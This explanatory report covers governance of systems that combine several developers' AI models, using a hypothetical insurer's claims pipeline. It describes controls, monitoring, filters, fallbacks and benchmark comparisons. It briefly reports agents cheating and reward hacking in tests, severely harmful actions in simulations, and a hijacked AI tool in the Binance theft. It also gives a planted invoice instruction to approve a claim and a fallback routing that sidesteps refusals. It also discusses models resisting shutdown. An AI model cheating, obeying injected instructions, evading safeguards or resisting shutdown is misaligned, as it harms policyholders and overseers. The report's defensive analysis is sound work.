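# Governing AI systems built on models from several developers

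## Systems that use models from several developers

A multi-model deployment is a system or organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) models from more than one developer. Most of these are large language models, which take in text or images and produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones, and many of their business customers buy from more than one of them. A firm that buys models from four suppliers cannot take all its questions about them to a single supplier. Each supplier runs its own tests and updates its models on its own timetable, and often only the firm can see how the four models behave together.

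In this report, the developer trains the model, the host runs it for customers, and the deployer uses it in its own work or product. The host may be the developer or another company, typically a cloud provider. One company can fill several of these roles, and one system can have several deployers. For example, Microsoft is a deployer because it builds other firms' models into the office assistant it sells, and a law firm that drafts contracts with that assistant is also a deployer.

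### An insurer's claims system

The example used throughout is a hypothetical home insurer that handles claims with four models, each from a different developer. A policyholder sends a plumber's invoice and photographs of a flooded kitchen. Model A summarizes them in a short record of the date, cause and amount. Model B compares the record with the policy and proposes paying the claim, refusing it, or passing it to a human adjuster. Model C reviews the proposal and approves it or sends it back. Model D replaces B during outages. The insurer runs a downloaded copy of model A on its own machines and uses B, C and D over the internet, through their developers' interfaces.

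Ordinary software surrounds the models. Every call to the four models passes through a gateway, which holds the access keys, keeps records and detects when B has stopped answering. Each model also has a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and code that make it a working part of the system. B's harness contains written instructions, a tool for looking up policies, and code that rejects answers in the wrong format. This harness makes B an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools. Permissions are also set outside the model. B can read the policy database, but only the payment software can release money, and only after C has cleared the claim.

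### Five ways of combining models

In the simplest arrangement, staff choose a model from a menu. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, writes that employees using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic within limits that their organisation sets. The menu changes often. According to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), Microsoft began adding Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest Fable model, to two parts of Copilot on 11 November 2026.

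A router takes the choice away from the user. Copilot's is called Auto, and Spataro describes it as balancing quality, speed and cost for each task, without giving the rule it follows. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, do give a rule for their own router. For each candidate model the router estimates the quality of the answer, Q, and the cost of producing it, C, and then selects the model with the highest value of

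(1 − λ) · Q − λ · C

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. At 0 only quality counts, and at 1 only cost.

Both estimates are hard to make because they depend on the earlier conversation. After a conversation about COVID symptoms, the question "what should I eat?" is a request for advice during illness, and a router that reads only the latest message will miss that. Cost depends on history too, because a model can reuse text it has recently processed. The Claude Sonnet prices that Xue and colleagues cite are $3.00 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fresh input and $0.30 for reused input. At those prices, continuing a 100,000-token conversation with the same model costs about three cents for the next reading. Switching to another model with a list price of $1.00 per million costs ten cents, because that model must process the whole conversation afresh. By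 tracking both kinds of history, their router matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best competing router in a test with five models. The formula doesn't account for whether anyone has validated the chosen model for the task. If the insurer wants that to count, it has to restrict the candidates beforehand.

In a chain, one model's output becomes another's input. Copilot's research agent works this way. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, a GPT model from OpenAI writes a report, and a Claude model from Anthropic then goes over it to improve its structure, completeness and sourcing. Customers who have enabled Anthropic's models get this by default. The same agent has a mode called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question and the software adds a summary of where they agree and differ.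 This mode is closer to a menu of models, except that the user chooses after seeing both reports.

A fallback model takes over when the usual one fails, refuses or is unavailable. This often happens because the customer has exceeded a limit on requests. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, draws on usage records from more than a thousand of the company's customers. In March 2026, about 2% of their model calls returned an error, and request limits caused nearly a third of those errors, about 8.4 million. In February, the error rate was 5%, and these limits caused 60% of the errors. Model D may therefore go unused for weeks and then handle a whole morning's claims. If the insurer also lets refusals trigger the switch, a request that B's safeguards blocked goes straight to a model with different safeguards.

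Finally, agents of different organisations can deal with each other. A repair firm's agent might send the insurer's agent an estimate and haggle over it. Each company can read the messages it receives, but it may not know which developer's model wrote them, or whether the other company has recently replaced that model. Good public evidence on how often agents of different organisations interact is hard to find, but it is probably still rare, since even agents inside a single company mostly work alone. Among Datadog's customers, 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single call to a service and only 18% involved three or more.

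Real systems combine these forms. The insurer's chain includes a fallback, and Copilot has a menu, a router and a chain.

### Who controls what

How much a deployer can decide depends mainly on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Some developers keep them secret and sell access to the model through an interface, while others publish them for download.

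| | Through the developer's interface | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer keeps them | The deployer holds a copy, which the developer cannot recall |
| Updates | The developer decides when a version changes or disappears | The deployer decides, and can keep an old version running |
| Built-in safeguards | Refusals the model learned in training, plus any filters on the developer's servers | Refusals from training only, which further training can weaken; the deployer must add its own filters |
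| Logs | The developer can record requests and answers; the deployer can record what it sent and received | The deployer can record everything; the developer sees nothing |
| Prompts | The deployer writes them; the developer may add instructions of its own | The deployer writes them |
| Tools and permissions | The deployer sets them, except for tools on the developer's servers | The deployer sets them |

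Model A will be the same next year unless the insurer replaces it, but nobody else will repair the insurer's copy if a flaw turns up. Model B's developer may keep improving it or may withdraw it. OpenAI's GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined for March 2026, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT. The model's future for business users was uncertain and depended on OpenAI.

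The table leaves out intermediaries, which are often present in practice. Until January 2026, Copilot customers who wanted Claude had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic a "subprocessor", a subcontractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract and oversight. A customer's administrator can switch Anthropic's models on or off. Microsoft turned them on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). At the time, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU did not cover Claude. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), Microsoft plans to bring Claude under that commitment and turn it on by default on 9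 December 2026.

An office can therefore end up with a multi-model deployment without doing anything. An administrator who turns Anthropic off, perhaps for data protection reasons, removes Claude from the menu and also removes the review step from the research agent's chain, because Claude is the reviewer there.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, added another layer in August 2025 when it launched USAi, a civilian platform that it presented as a secure place to experiment with AI and adopt it. The Defense Department has its own platform. USAi consists of a chat assistant, a single programming interface to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a console where agencies can track their usage and compare models. It was free to agencies at first, but since September 2026 they have paid a platform fee plus the cost of what they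 use. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that Ryan Palmer, GSA's lead AI architect, argues for a shared service because GSA does most of the "boring work" of purchasing and testing, so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key". This saves work if many agencies would otherwise run the same checks. But a benefits office still has to test how a model handles its own files, because a central test of general ability doesn't measure that.

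### Why organisations use several

Price and skill usually come up together as reasons for combining models. "No single lab is the best at everything," writes Spataro, who is selling a product that combines models from several labs. Datadog recommends light, cheap models for extracting and labelling information and the most capable models for combining it, which is roughly how the insurer divides work between A and B. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study based on a survey and interviews, found similar reasoning among teams that already run agents. Teams in 17 of its 20 case studies relied on closed commercial models. The other three used openly available models, for reasons such as having so much work that a commercial model would have been too expensive.

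The same study also found that some teams use two models because they cannot easily consolidate on one. Over time, teams fit their prompts and tests to a particular model's behavior, and a newer model can break them. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside its replacement.

Outages and request limits can interrupt a service, but an agency can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to the supplier's technology. On 27 February 2026 GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi, after President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 26 March a federal court in California paused the directive, and GSA reversed the removal. An agency that had built a service on Claude alone would have had to find a substitute within weeks.

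Bargaining power is the motive companies are least likely to state, though some come close. The bank JPMorgan built its internal AI portal, which serves over 200,000 employees, so that it could move between outside models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) quotes the bank's chief data and analytics officer describing the aim as "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and describes the design as protection against dependence on one vendor. A customer that can leave at short notice is in a better position to negotiate, even if it never leaves.

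### How common the practice is

There seems to be no representative survey of how many organisations use models from several developers, let alone how many combine them in one system.

The closest figures from a company that does not sell models come from Ramp, a payments firm that can see its business customers' purchases. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reported around the start of 2026 that 16% of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) put the overlap at 52% of customers who used either company, and gave adoption rates of 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. If all three numbers refer to the same group of businesses, about 23% of them were using both by then. Ramp's customers do not represent the whole economy, and a firm that pays both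 developers may use their models in separate departments and never in the same system. The count could also be too low, because it covers only two developers and records of direct payments would miss a firm that gets Claude through Copilot.

The practice looks more common among very large companies. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers were using three or more families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. This figure should be read with caution. It includes models on trial, and it matches a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which, as The Decoder notes, questioned only 100 executives and is an investor in OpenAI. Two other results from that survey give a firmer minimum. It found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's.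 Those add up to 122%, so at least 22% must have used both in production.

Higher figures often count models rather than developers. More than 70% of Datadog's customers use three or more models, and 59% of the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* coordinate several, but a customer's or agent's models could all come from one developer, such as OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether businesses will keep using models from several developers. Kharazian suggests that the overlap may exist because different teams have settled on different tools, or because businesses are trying a second vendor before choosing one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* argues that the practice will last, because only 11% of teams changed providers in a year while the share of firms with three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. That rise is weak evidence, since it could also happen if firms were still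 trying out vendors. Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, which suggests that customers are still moving between vendors, although the two switching figures measure different things. The bank portals are more persuasive evidence that the practice will last, because JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have already paid for software that makes changing models easy and have little reason to give it up once they have a favourite.

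## Which controls survive a change of model

Software that makes it easy to change models can also increase the risk of losing safeguards. Shayimamba Conco, of the security company Check Point, describes a migration that looks ready for approval. The new model did better in tests and costs less, and the application will serve the same users and process the same data. But the access rules, data protection, record-keeping and human approval may all depend on settings in the old supplier's platform, so somebody has to check which will still work after the switch. The insurer would need to make the same check if it replaced model B, which proposes whether to pay a claim.

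### The argument for common controls

A control is any measure that limits what a system can do or catches and corrects what it does wrong. The argument for giving every model in a system the same minimum controls has four premises:

1. Models differ in how often they misbehave.
2. The model behind a given use changes often.
3. Some controls belong to one developer and disappear when the deployer stops using that developer's model.
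4. A weak model that handles little of the work can still cause most of the harm.

A deployer should set its minimum controls for each use, such as deciding home insurance claims, and not for whichever model currently handles that use.

There is good evidence that models behave differently. In tests by the security startup Gray Swan, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models in use also change often. Microsoft keeps adding models to Copilot's menu, and GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform and restored it within a few months. Fallbacks change the model even faster. When B stops answering, D takes over within seconds, without anyone approving the switch at the time.

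An organisation could avoid some of this by buying from one developer, which is simpler to govern because there is one contract, one set of data terms and one company to call when something goes wrong. But models from the same developer can still be very different. In the same tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a firm that bought only from Google would still need controls that work for both. It would also have no substitute if all of Google's models went down together. A single supplier is probably the better choice for a small office with one low-risk use and staff who can do the work by hand during an outage. It suits the insurer less well, since claims arrive in bulk after a storm and policyholders need answers quickly.

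Conco defines a use of AI by who or what is using it, for which purpose, with what data and with what possible outcomes. In this account, five requirements stay with the use when the model changes: a known user and an accountable owner, a permitted purpose, limits on data, limits on outputs and actions, and enough evidence to investigate what happened. To find the gaps, Conco suggests imagining that the supplier changes tomorrow. Would the same people still have access, and would the same rules on data apply? Would the system still block the same actions and send the same decisions to a human? Would security staff see the same evidence, and would the change trigger new tests? Check Point sells a gateway for enforcing rules of this kind, so Conco has a commercial reason to recommend them, but anyone can ask these questions without buying the gateway.

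The premises show only that controls tied to one model are not enough. Controls shared by all the models may or may not be good enough, depending on the control. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting models while they run, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use at major providers. That is encouraging for the insurer, but the result holds only for a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability, which fits a company policing its own system better than a government policing a hostile state. The ratings also measure whether the technology exists, not how much misbehaviour it stops.

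### How a minor model can cause most of the failures

The premise about rarely used models is a matter of arithmetic. If each model handles a share s of the runs and fails in a fraction f of them, the failure rate of the whole system is

R = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Suppose that B handles 95% of the insurer's proposals and fails in 0.8% of them, while D handles the other 5% and fails in 62.8%. Then

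R = (0.95 × 0.8%) + (0.05 × 62.8%) = 0.76% + 3.14% = 3.9%

Out of 10,000 claims, B would mishandle 76 and D would mishandle 314. D would handle a twentieth of the claims but cause about four fifths of the failures. A manager who looked only at B's test results would expect a failure rate of 0.8%, but the actual rate would be almost five times as high. At these failure rates, D causes half of all failures once it handles about 1.3% of the claims.

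A share of 5% is realistic for a fallback model. If every error triggers the switch, the share equals the error rate, which Datadog found to be 5% among its customers' model calls in February 2026. At the 2% Datadog found in March, R would be about 2.0%, and D would still cause three fifths of the failures.

The same sum shows that the model a company uses most may not be the best place to concentrate its safeguards. If a check halves the failures of any model it covers, installing it only on B, the insurer's main model, lowers R from 3.9% to 3.5%. Installing it only on D lowers R to 2.3%, and installing it on both lowers R to just under 2%.

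All of this makes the large assumption that failure rates in tests carry over to real use. Gray Swan's scenarios test whether agents cheat, and agents deciding claims may have fewer opportunities to do so. If both models failed a hundred times less often in real work, R would be 0.039% and the problem might not justify much spending. D would still cause four fifths of the failures, because its share depends only on the ratio between the two rates. The conclusion is weaker if that ratio is smaller. If D failed in 8% of runs, R would be 1.2% and D would cause about a third of the failures.

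The sum could also understate the problem. If refusals trigger the switch, the requests that reach D are likely to be riskier than the average claim. R also counts every failure equally, whether it is a spelling mistake in a letter or a $40,000 payment to a fraudster. To estimate harm, the insurer would have to multiply each term by the average cost of a failure. The insurer can do little about how often D fails, but it can give D less of the work and use permissions and spending limits to reduce the cost of each mistake.

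### What happens when the insurer replaces model B

Suppose that the insurer switches B to another developer's model and changes nothing else. The table gives the result for nine common controls.

| Control | After the switch | What the insurer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Lost | What the new model refuses, and what it doesn't |
| The developer's misuse filters | Lost | Whether the new developer or host has any |
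| Separate input and output filters | Carry over, but need recalibration | Misses and false alarms on the new model's text |
| Tool permissions | Carry over if the insurer's software enforces them | Whether any rule exists only in the prompt |
| Sandbox | Carries over if the insurer runs it | Whether the new model can get out |
| Human approval | Carries over, but needs recalibration | How many cases reach staff, and which ones |
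| Spending limits | Limits on payments carry over; limits on model use need recalibration | The new model's price and typical usage |
| Logging | Gateway records carry over; the developer's records and the model's reasoning text may not | Whether staff can still reconstruct a decision |
| Stopping a task midway | Carries over if the insurer can cut off access | What a half-finished task leaves behind |

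#### Safeguards that belong to the developer

B's developer trained it to refuse certain requests, such as help with forging an invoice. The insurer cannot move that training to another model, and shouldn't assume that the replacement will refuse the same requests. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku to label 32,460 conversations as safe or unsafe and to name the type of any violation. The three models fully agreed on 62% of the conversations, and people had to settle the other 38%. That 38% overstates the disagreement about what is safe, because two models could both call a conversation unsafe but name different types of violation. A model may also refuse requests by different rules from those it uses to label them.

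Refusals can also disappear without a change of developer. According to Ansari, fine-tuning (further training on a deployer's own examples) removes the enforcement controls inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. If the insurer fine-tuned its downloaded copy of model A on old claims, it would have to test the refusals again.

A developer's misuse filters protect the insurer only while the insurer sends its requests to that developer. A new developer may have better filters, but a downloaded model would come with none.

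#### Filters that the insurer runs itself

A separate filter is usually a small model that labels incoming or outgoing messages safe or unsafe. It can still be used after a change of model because it can read any developer's text, but its accuracy may vary with the source of the text. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several filters on conversations from one group of sources, then tested four of them on two sources left out of the training. They scored the filters by F1, which is high only if a filter catches most of the unsafe messages and most of its alarms are correct. The four filters scored about 90 or 91 out of 100 on the familiar sources and between 37 and 66 on the unfamiliar ones. A filter that never raised a false alarm would score 37 if it missed 77% of the unsafe messages.

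Accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter labels correctly, showed little of this drop. It fell only from 88–89% to 81–85%, because a filter can score well by passing safe messages when most messages are safe. The insurer has the same problem, since most claims are honest, so it should check how many bad outputs a filter catches as well as how often the filter is right.

These results support the objection that fitted controls can be stronger than general ones. Fine-tuning one filter, Llama Guard 3 8B, raised its score from 70 to 90 on the familiar sources, but the fine-tuned filter scored 66 on the unfamiliar sources. The experiment changed the source of the conversations, not the model that the filter was guarding, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing B. I expect replacing B to weaken an output filter more than an input filter, because policyholders will keep writing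 the same kinds of messages while B's replacement will write differently.

To recalibrate a filter, staff label a sample of the new model's outputs, run the filter over them and adjust its alarm threshold. Monitors, which review an agent's actions or reasoning, also need recalibrating.

#### Permissions and the Binance theft

The insurer's own systems enforce the limits on what B may read and on what can release money, so those limits apply to any model that replaces B. An instruction in B's prompt, such as "never open medical records", works only as long as the model follows it. Filters alone cannot enforce the limits either. In an example from Mo and colleagues, an agent deletes emails without the user's permission, which breaks a safety rule but may not match any category of harmful content.

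In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to a November 2026 report by Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

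If Segal is right, the main problem in the theft was access. An attacker who takes over an AI tool can do whatever the tool is permitted to do, whichever developer's model it uses. A better-behaved model might have refused some of the attacker's requests, but only if they looked different from ordinary work. Narrow permissions would have limited the damage whether or not the model refused. It is less clear by how much, because attackers who had spent months preparing and needed no AI for the other steps might have found an employee's account to use instead.

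A more general weakness of permissions is that they restrict what kinds of action a model can take, but not how well it performs them. B's replacement could wrongly refuse one valid claim in ten without exceeding its permissions. Only model C, a human adjuster or a test on past claims would reveal these errors.

#### Sandboxes, human approval and spending limits

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which an agent can run code without reaching anything outside. The sandbox stays in place after the switch if the insurer runs it, but the insurer loses it if B ran its code on its developer's servers. A sandbox that contained a weaker model may fail to contain a stronger one, so the insurer should test it again after an upgrade.

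The written procedure for human approval survives a change of model, but the work that reaches the reviewers changes. If B passed 300 of every 10,000 claims to adjusters and its replacement passes 900, the same staff has a third as much time for each claim. If the replacement passes only 50, adjusters check 250 fewer claims than before. Adjusters also learn which errors a model tends to make, and an adjuster who knows that B often misreads handwritten dates may not notice that the new model gets the dates right and the amounts wrong.

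A cap on payments, such as $2,000 per claim without a human signature, needs no adjustment when the model changes, but a cap on the cost of running the model does. At the prices Xue and colleagues used for their router, $300 buys 100 million tokens of fresh input from a model priced at $3.00 per million, and 300 million from one priced at $1.00. An agent stuck in a loop on the cheaper model could run three times as long before reaching the cap.

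#### Logging, stopping a task and the shared gateway

The gateway can record every request and answer, whichever model is behind it. Gaps appear when teams set up logging differently. Conco gives the example of a team that records only prompts, so that nobody can later see which tools the model used. The model's written reasoning is harder to keep, because some interfaces return it in full and others return a summary or nothing.

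Common rules may end up requiring only what the weakest interface supports. If one of the insurer's four models returns no reasoning, a rule that all four can meet cannot require it, and the insurer may stop collecting it from the other three. The insurer can avoid this by starting from what each use requires. If adjusters need to see the reasons for every refused claim, a model that cannot supply them is unsuitable for refusing claims, however cheap it is. This leaves the insurer with fewer possible fallbacks. Where the reasoning is merely helpful, the insurer can record it when it is available and not rely on it.

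Stopping a task midway works for any model if the insurer can revoke its access to tools. The agent may go on producing text, but it can no longer change anything. If the task runs on the developer's servers, the insurer may depend on that developer's stop button. Stopping also doesn't undo the steps already taken. If B has written to a policyholder that the money is coming and the insurer halts the task before payment, someone has to find the letter and decide what to do. A replacement that performs the steps in a different order will leave different problems to fix when it is stopped.

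Many of these controls run through the gateway, which makes it a single point of failure. If B and D are each down 1% of the time, at unrelated moments, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time would then cause about ten times as much lost service as simultaneous outages of the two models. Security is the greater worry, because the gateway holds the access keys for all four models, and an intruder who controls it could read every claim and switch off the logs.

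The insurer can reduce the danger by enforcing its most important limits outside the gateway. If the payment software checks the $2,000 cap and the human signature itself, an intruder in the gateway still cannot pay out a large claim. The gateway should also block requests when its checks stop working, although this makes the system somewhat less available. Without a gateway, a single failure would do less damage, but the insurer would have to maintain four sets of keys, logs and filters, giving staff more chances to misconfigure something.

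### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's insider-risk argument

In autumn 2026, Microsoft published a proposal to attach rules to models, and its chief executive published another to attach them to everything around the models.

On 14 September Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models and opened a six-week consultation. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes its clauses. The models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. When they work on their own, they need an agreed stopping condition and new authorization to continue past it. Instructions that a model finds in files, web pages or messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. If an insurer used such a model to process claims, a line of tiny print on a plumber's invoice telling it to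 approve the claim should have no effect. If a model could finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

These rules are sensible, and several are specific enough to test, but they would no longer apply if a product switched to another developer's model. The draft does not cover other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so in a product that offers several models, the protection depends on which one responds. Microsoft also describes the document as a guide to intended behaviour, not a guarantee. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version near the end of the year to guide models from 2027.

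Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which is part of its contract terms, requires customers to put strong technical controls on the inputs and outputs of every application they build with its AI services, including the application's decisions and actions. This obligation stays with the application when the model changes.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued on 10 October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat advanced models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, so a supplier's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and cites a security principle from the 1970s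 that software should be unable to bypass or alter the controls that limit it.

No model should check its own work or be the only support for an important outcome. Every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. Companies should test the whole system continuously, including how it fails, and should decide for themselves what a model can access. Validation should be independent of the model being examined. Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and an authorized person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task. When something goes wrong, the company should tell those affected and share the lessons with the industry.

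Nadella differs most clearly from the draft code on shutdown. The code calls for a model that will not resist being shut down, while he wants a switch that works even if the model resists. A company that changes models keeps only the switch. The two safeguards are compatible, and a company would want both.

Microsoft sells products that surround other companies' models, so it benefits if customers accept Nadella's argument that the models are replaceable and the surrounding software is the source of trust. Nadella calls readable reasoning non-negotiable but concedes that it isn't dependable enough on its own. He also recommends using models to check each other but warns that this can produce one opaque model monitored by another. The insurer's model C is this kind of monitor, so the payment software needs limits that don't depend on C's judgement.

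*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella repeated the comparison with employees in Sydney in November, and said that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. The comparison is helpful because companies already know how to manage these for staff. It is limited because the model behind an agent's identity can change overnight. The insurer's records should therefore name the model and version behind each decision, as well as the agent. Otherwise an investigator who finds a run of bad decisions by "the claims agent" may not discover that D made nearly all of them.

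### A common minimum with additions for each model

The usual reply to the objections is to use two layers of controls, with a minimum that applies to every model and additions that use what a particular model or developer offers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a similar internal approach, in which a revised company standard separates core requirements from those for particular scenarios, and the duties of developers from those of deployers. Conco likewise accepts lighter controls for a tool that summarizes internal documents than for an agent that handles customers' money.

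This seems right to me as a structure, but it leaves open how strong the minimum has to be.

 The traffic calculation gives a way to set it. Suppose that the insurer will accept a failure rate of 1%. B's failures already use up 0.76 points of that, which leaves 0.24 for D. The insurer then has several options:

- install a common control that stops 74% of both models' failures
- install a control on D alone that stops 92% of its failures
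- cut D's share of the work from 5% to about 0.3%
- choose a different fallback, one that fails in less than 4.8% of runs

Choosing a better fallback is probably the easiest option. Stopping 92% of a model's failures would be hard for any filter, given how badly the filters that Mo and colleagues tested did on unfamiliar material.

The main danger of the layered approach is that people come to rely on the model-specific additions. If the misuse filter run by B's developer catches most forged invoices, the insurer's own filter is rarely tested, and nobody learns how weak it is until an outage sends the claims to D. The insurer can find out sooner by mixing some forgeries into a batch of old claims and running them through D with only the common controls switched on. If too many forgeries get through, the insurer should limit what D may do. For example, D could sort claims and draft letters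 during an outage while adjusters make every payment decision.

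## Comparing different developers' models with the same test

An insurer that wants a safer fallback than model D will probably start with the developers' own published results. Suppose it needs a model that stays within its task. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Claude Mythos 5.1's runs in a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a test of how models respond to difficult or impossible tasks. The insurer can't conclude from these numbers that GPT-6 Astra is safer, because each company picked its own test and decided what counted as a violation, and Anthropic's test may have been harder.

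Two results are comparable if the difference between them comes from the models and not from the way someone tested them.

### What has to match

An evaluator should hold eight conditions constant across models, or at least report them.

| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Two versions with nearly the same name can behave very differently |
| Harness | It determines what the model remembers and how the task looks to it |
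| Tools | Web access or a calculator makes some hard tasks easy |
| Time and token budget | A low limit cuts off models that reason at length |
| Number of attempts | More tries raise the chance of at least one success |
| System prompt | These standing instructions may or may not mention the rule under test |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter may block a request before the model receives it |
| Judge | People, programs and models disagree about what counts as success |

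The number of attempts a test allows can reverse the ranking of two models. If a model produces a convincing forged invoice in 20% of attempts, the chance that it produces at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A second model that succeeds in 40% of attempts is better at the task, but if its evaluator allowed only one attempt, its score will be 40%, less than half the first model's.

Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations lists them among the effects that can undermine a result, along with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring. A model that refuses 50 of 100 tasks and cheats on 5 of the others has a cheating rate of 5% if the evaluator counts refusals as honest runs and 10% if the evaluator leaves them out. Either method is defensible, but a comparison has to use the same one for every model.

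Some test conditions cannot be made the same for every model. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same token budget lets one model write more text than another. A closed model may also have filters that only its developer can switch off.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

Even when an evaluator can test every model under identical conditions, it may be better to use whatever settings bring out each model's best performance. Identical conditions show how models compare when they get the same help, while tailored settings show what each can do when set up by someone who knows it well. The latter usually matters more for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker won't stick to a standard setup.

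The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The model must work out the goal and rules, and it scores well if it needs few actions compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with a setup adapted to its provider (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on that setup. Fable 5.2 therefore leads by 8.7 points when both models use the standard setup, but trails by 21 points if its standard score is compared with Astra's adapted one.

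The two setups differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

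According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It has since begun to publish scores with those settings as well. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write, while the "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

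A shared harness stops a developer from winning through clever engineering around the model, but it favours models that write good notes over models trained to rely on private reasoning. Scores can also depend on how much a model is set to reason. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on that setting, while with the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $19,000, less than the standard-harness runs that scored 62.7% (about $26,000) and 38.6% at medium effort ($48,000).

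A fair comparison of the models' best performances would give Fable 5.2 a setup adapted to Anthropic's features. Fable could at most tie with Astra, which already has the maximum score. It might well do so, because Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%.

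Publishing both scores helps only if people don't compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was widely compared, including by The Next Web itself, with another model's 7.8% on a different harness.

The insurer needs a third kind of comparison, because it will run the winner in its own harness. The harness's prompts already suit B, so any other model tested with them starts at a disadvantage. A sensible compromise is to have an engineer spend two days adapting the harness to each candidate, then run all the candidates on the same past claims. This is less exact than testing under identical conditions but closer to what the insurer would experience after switching.

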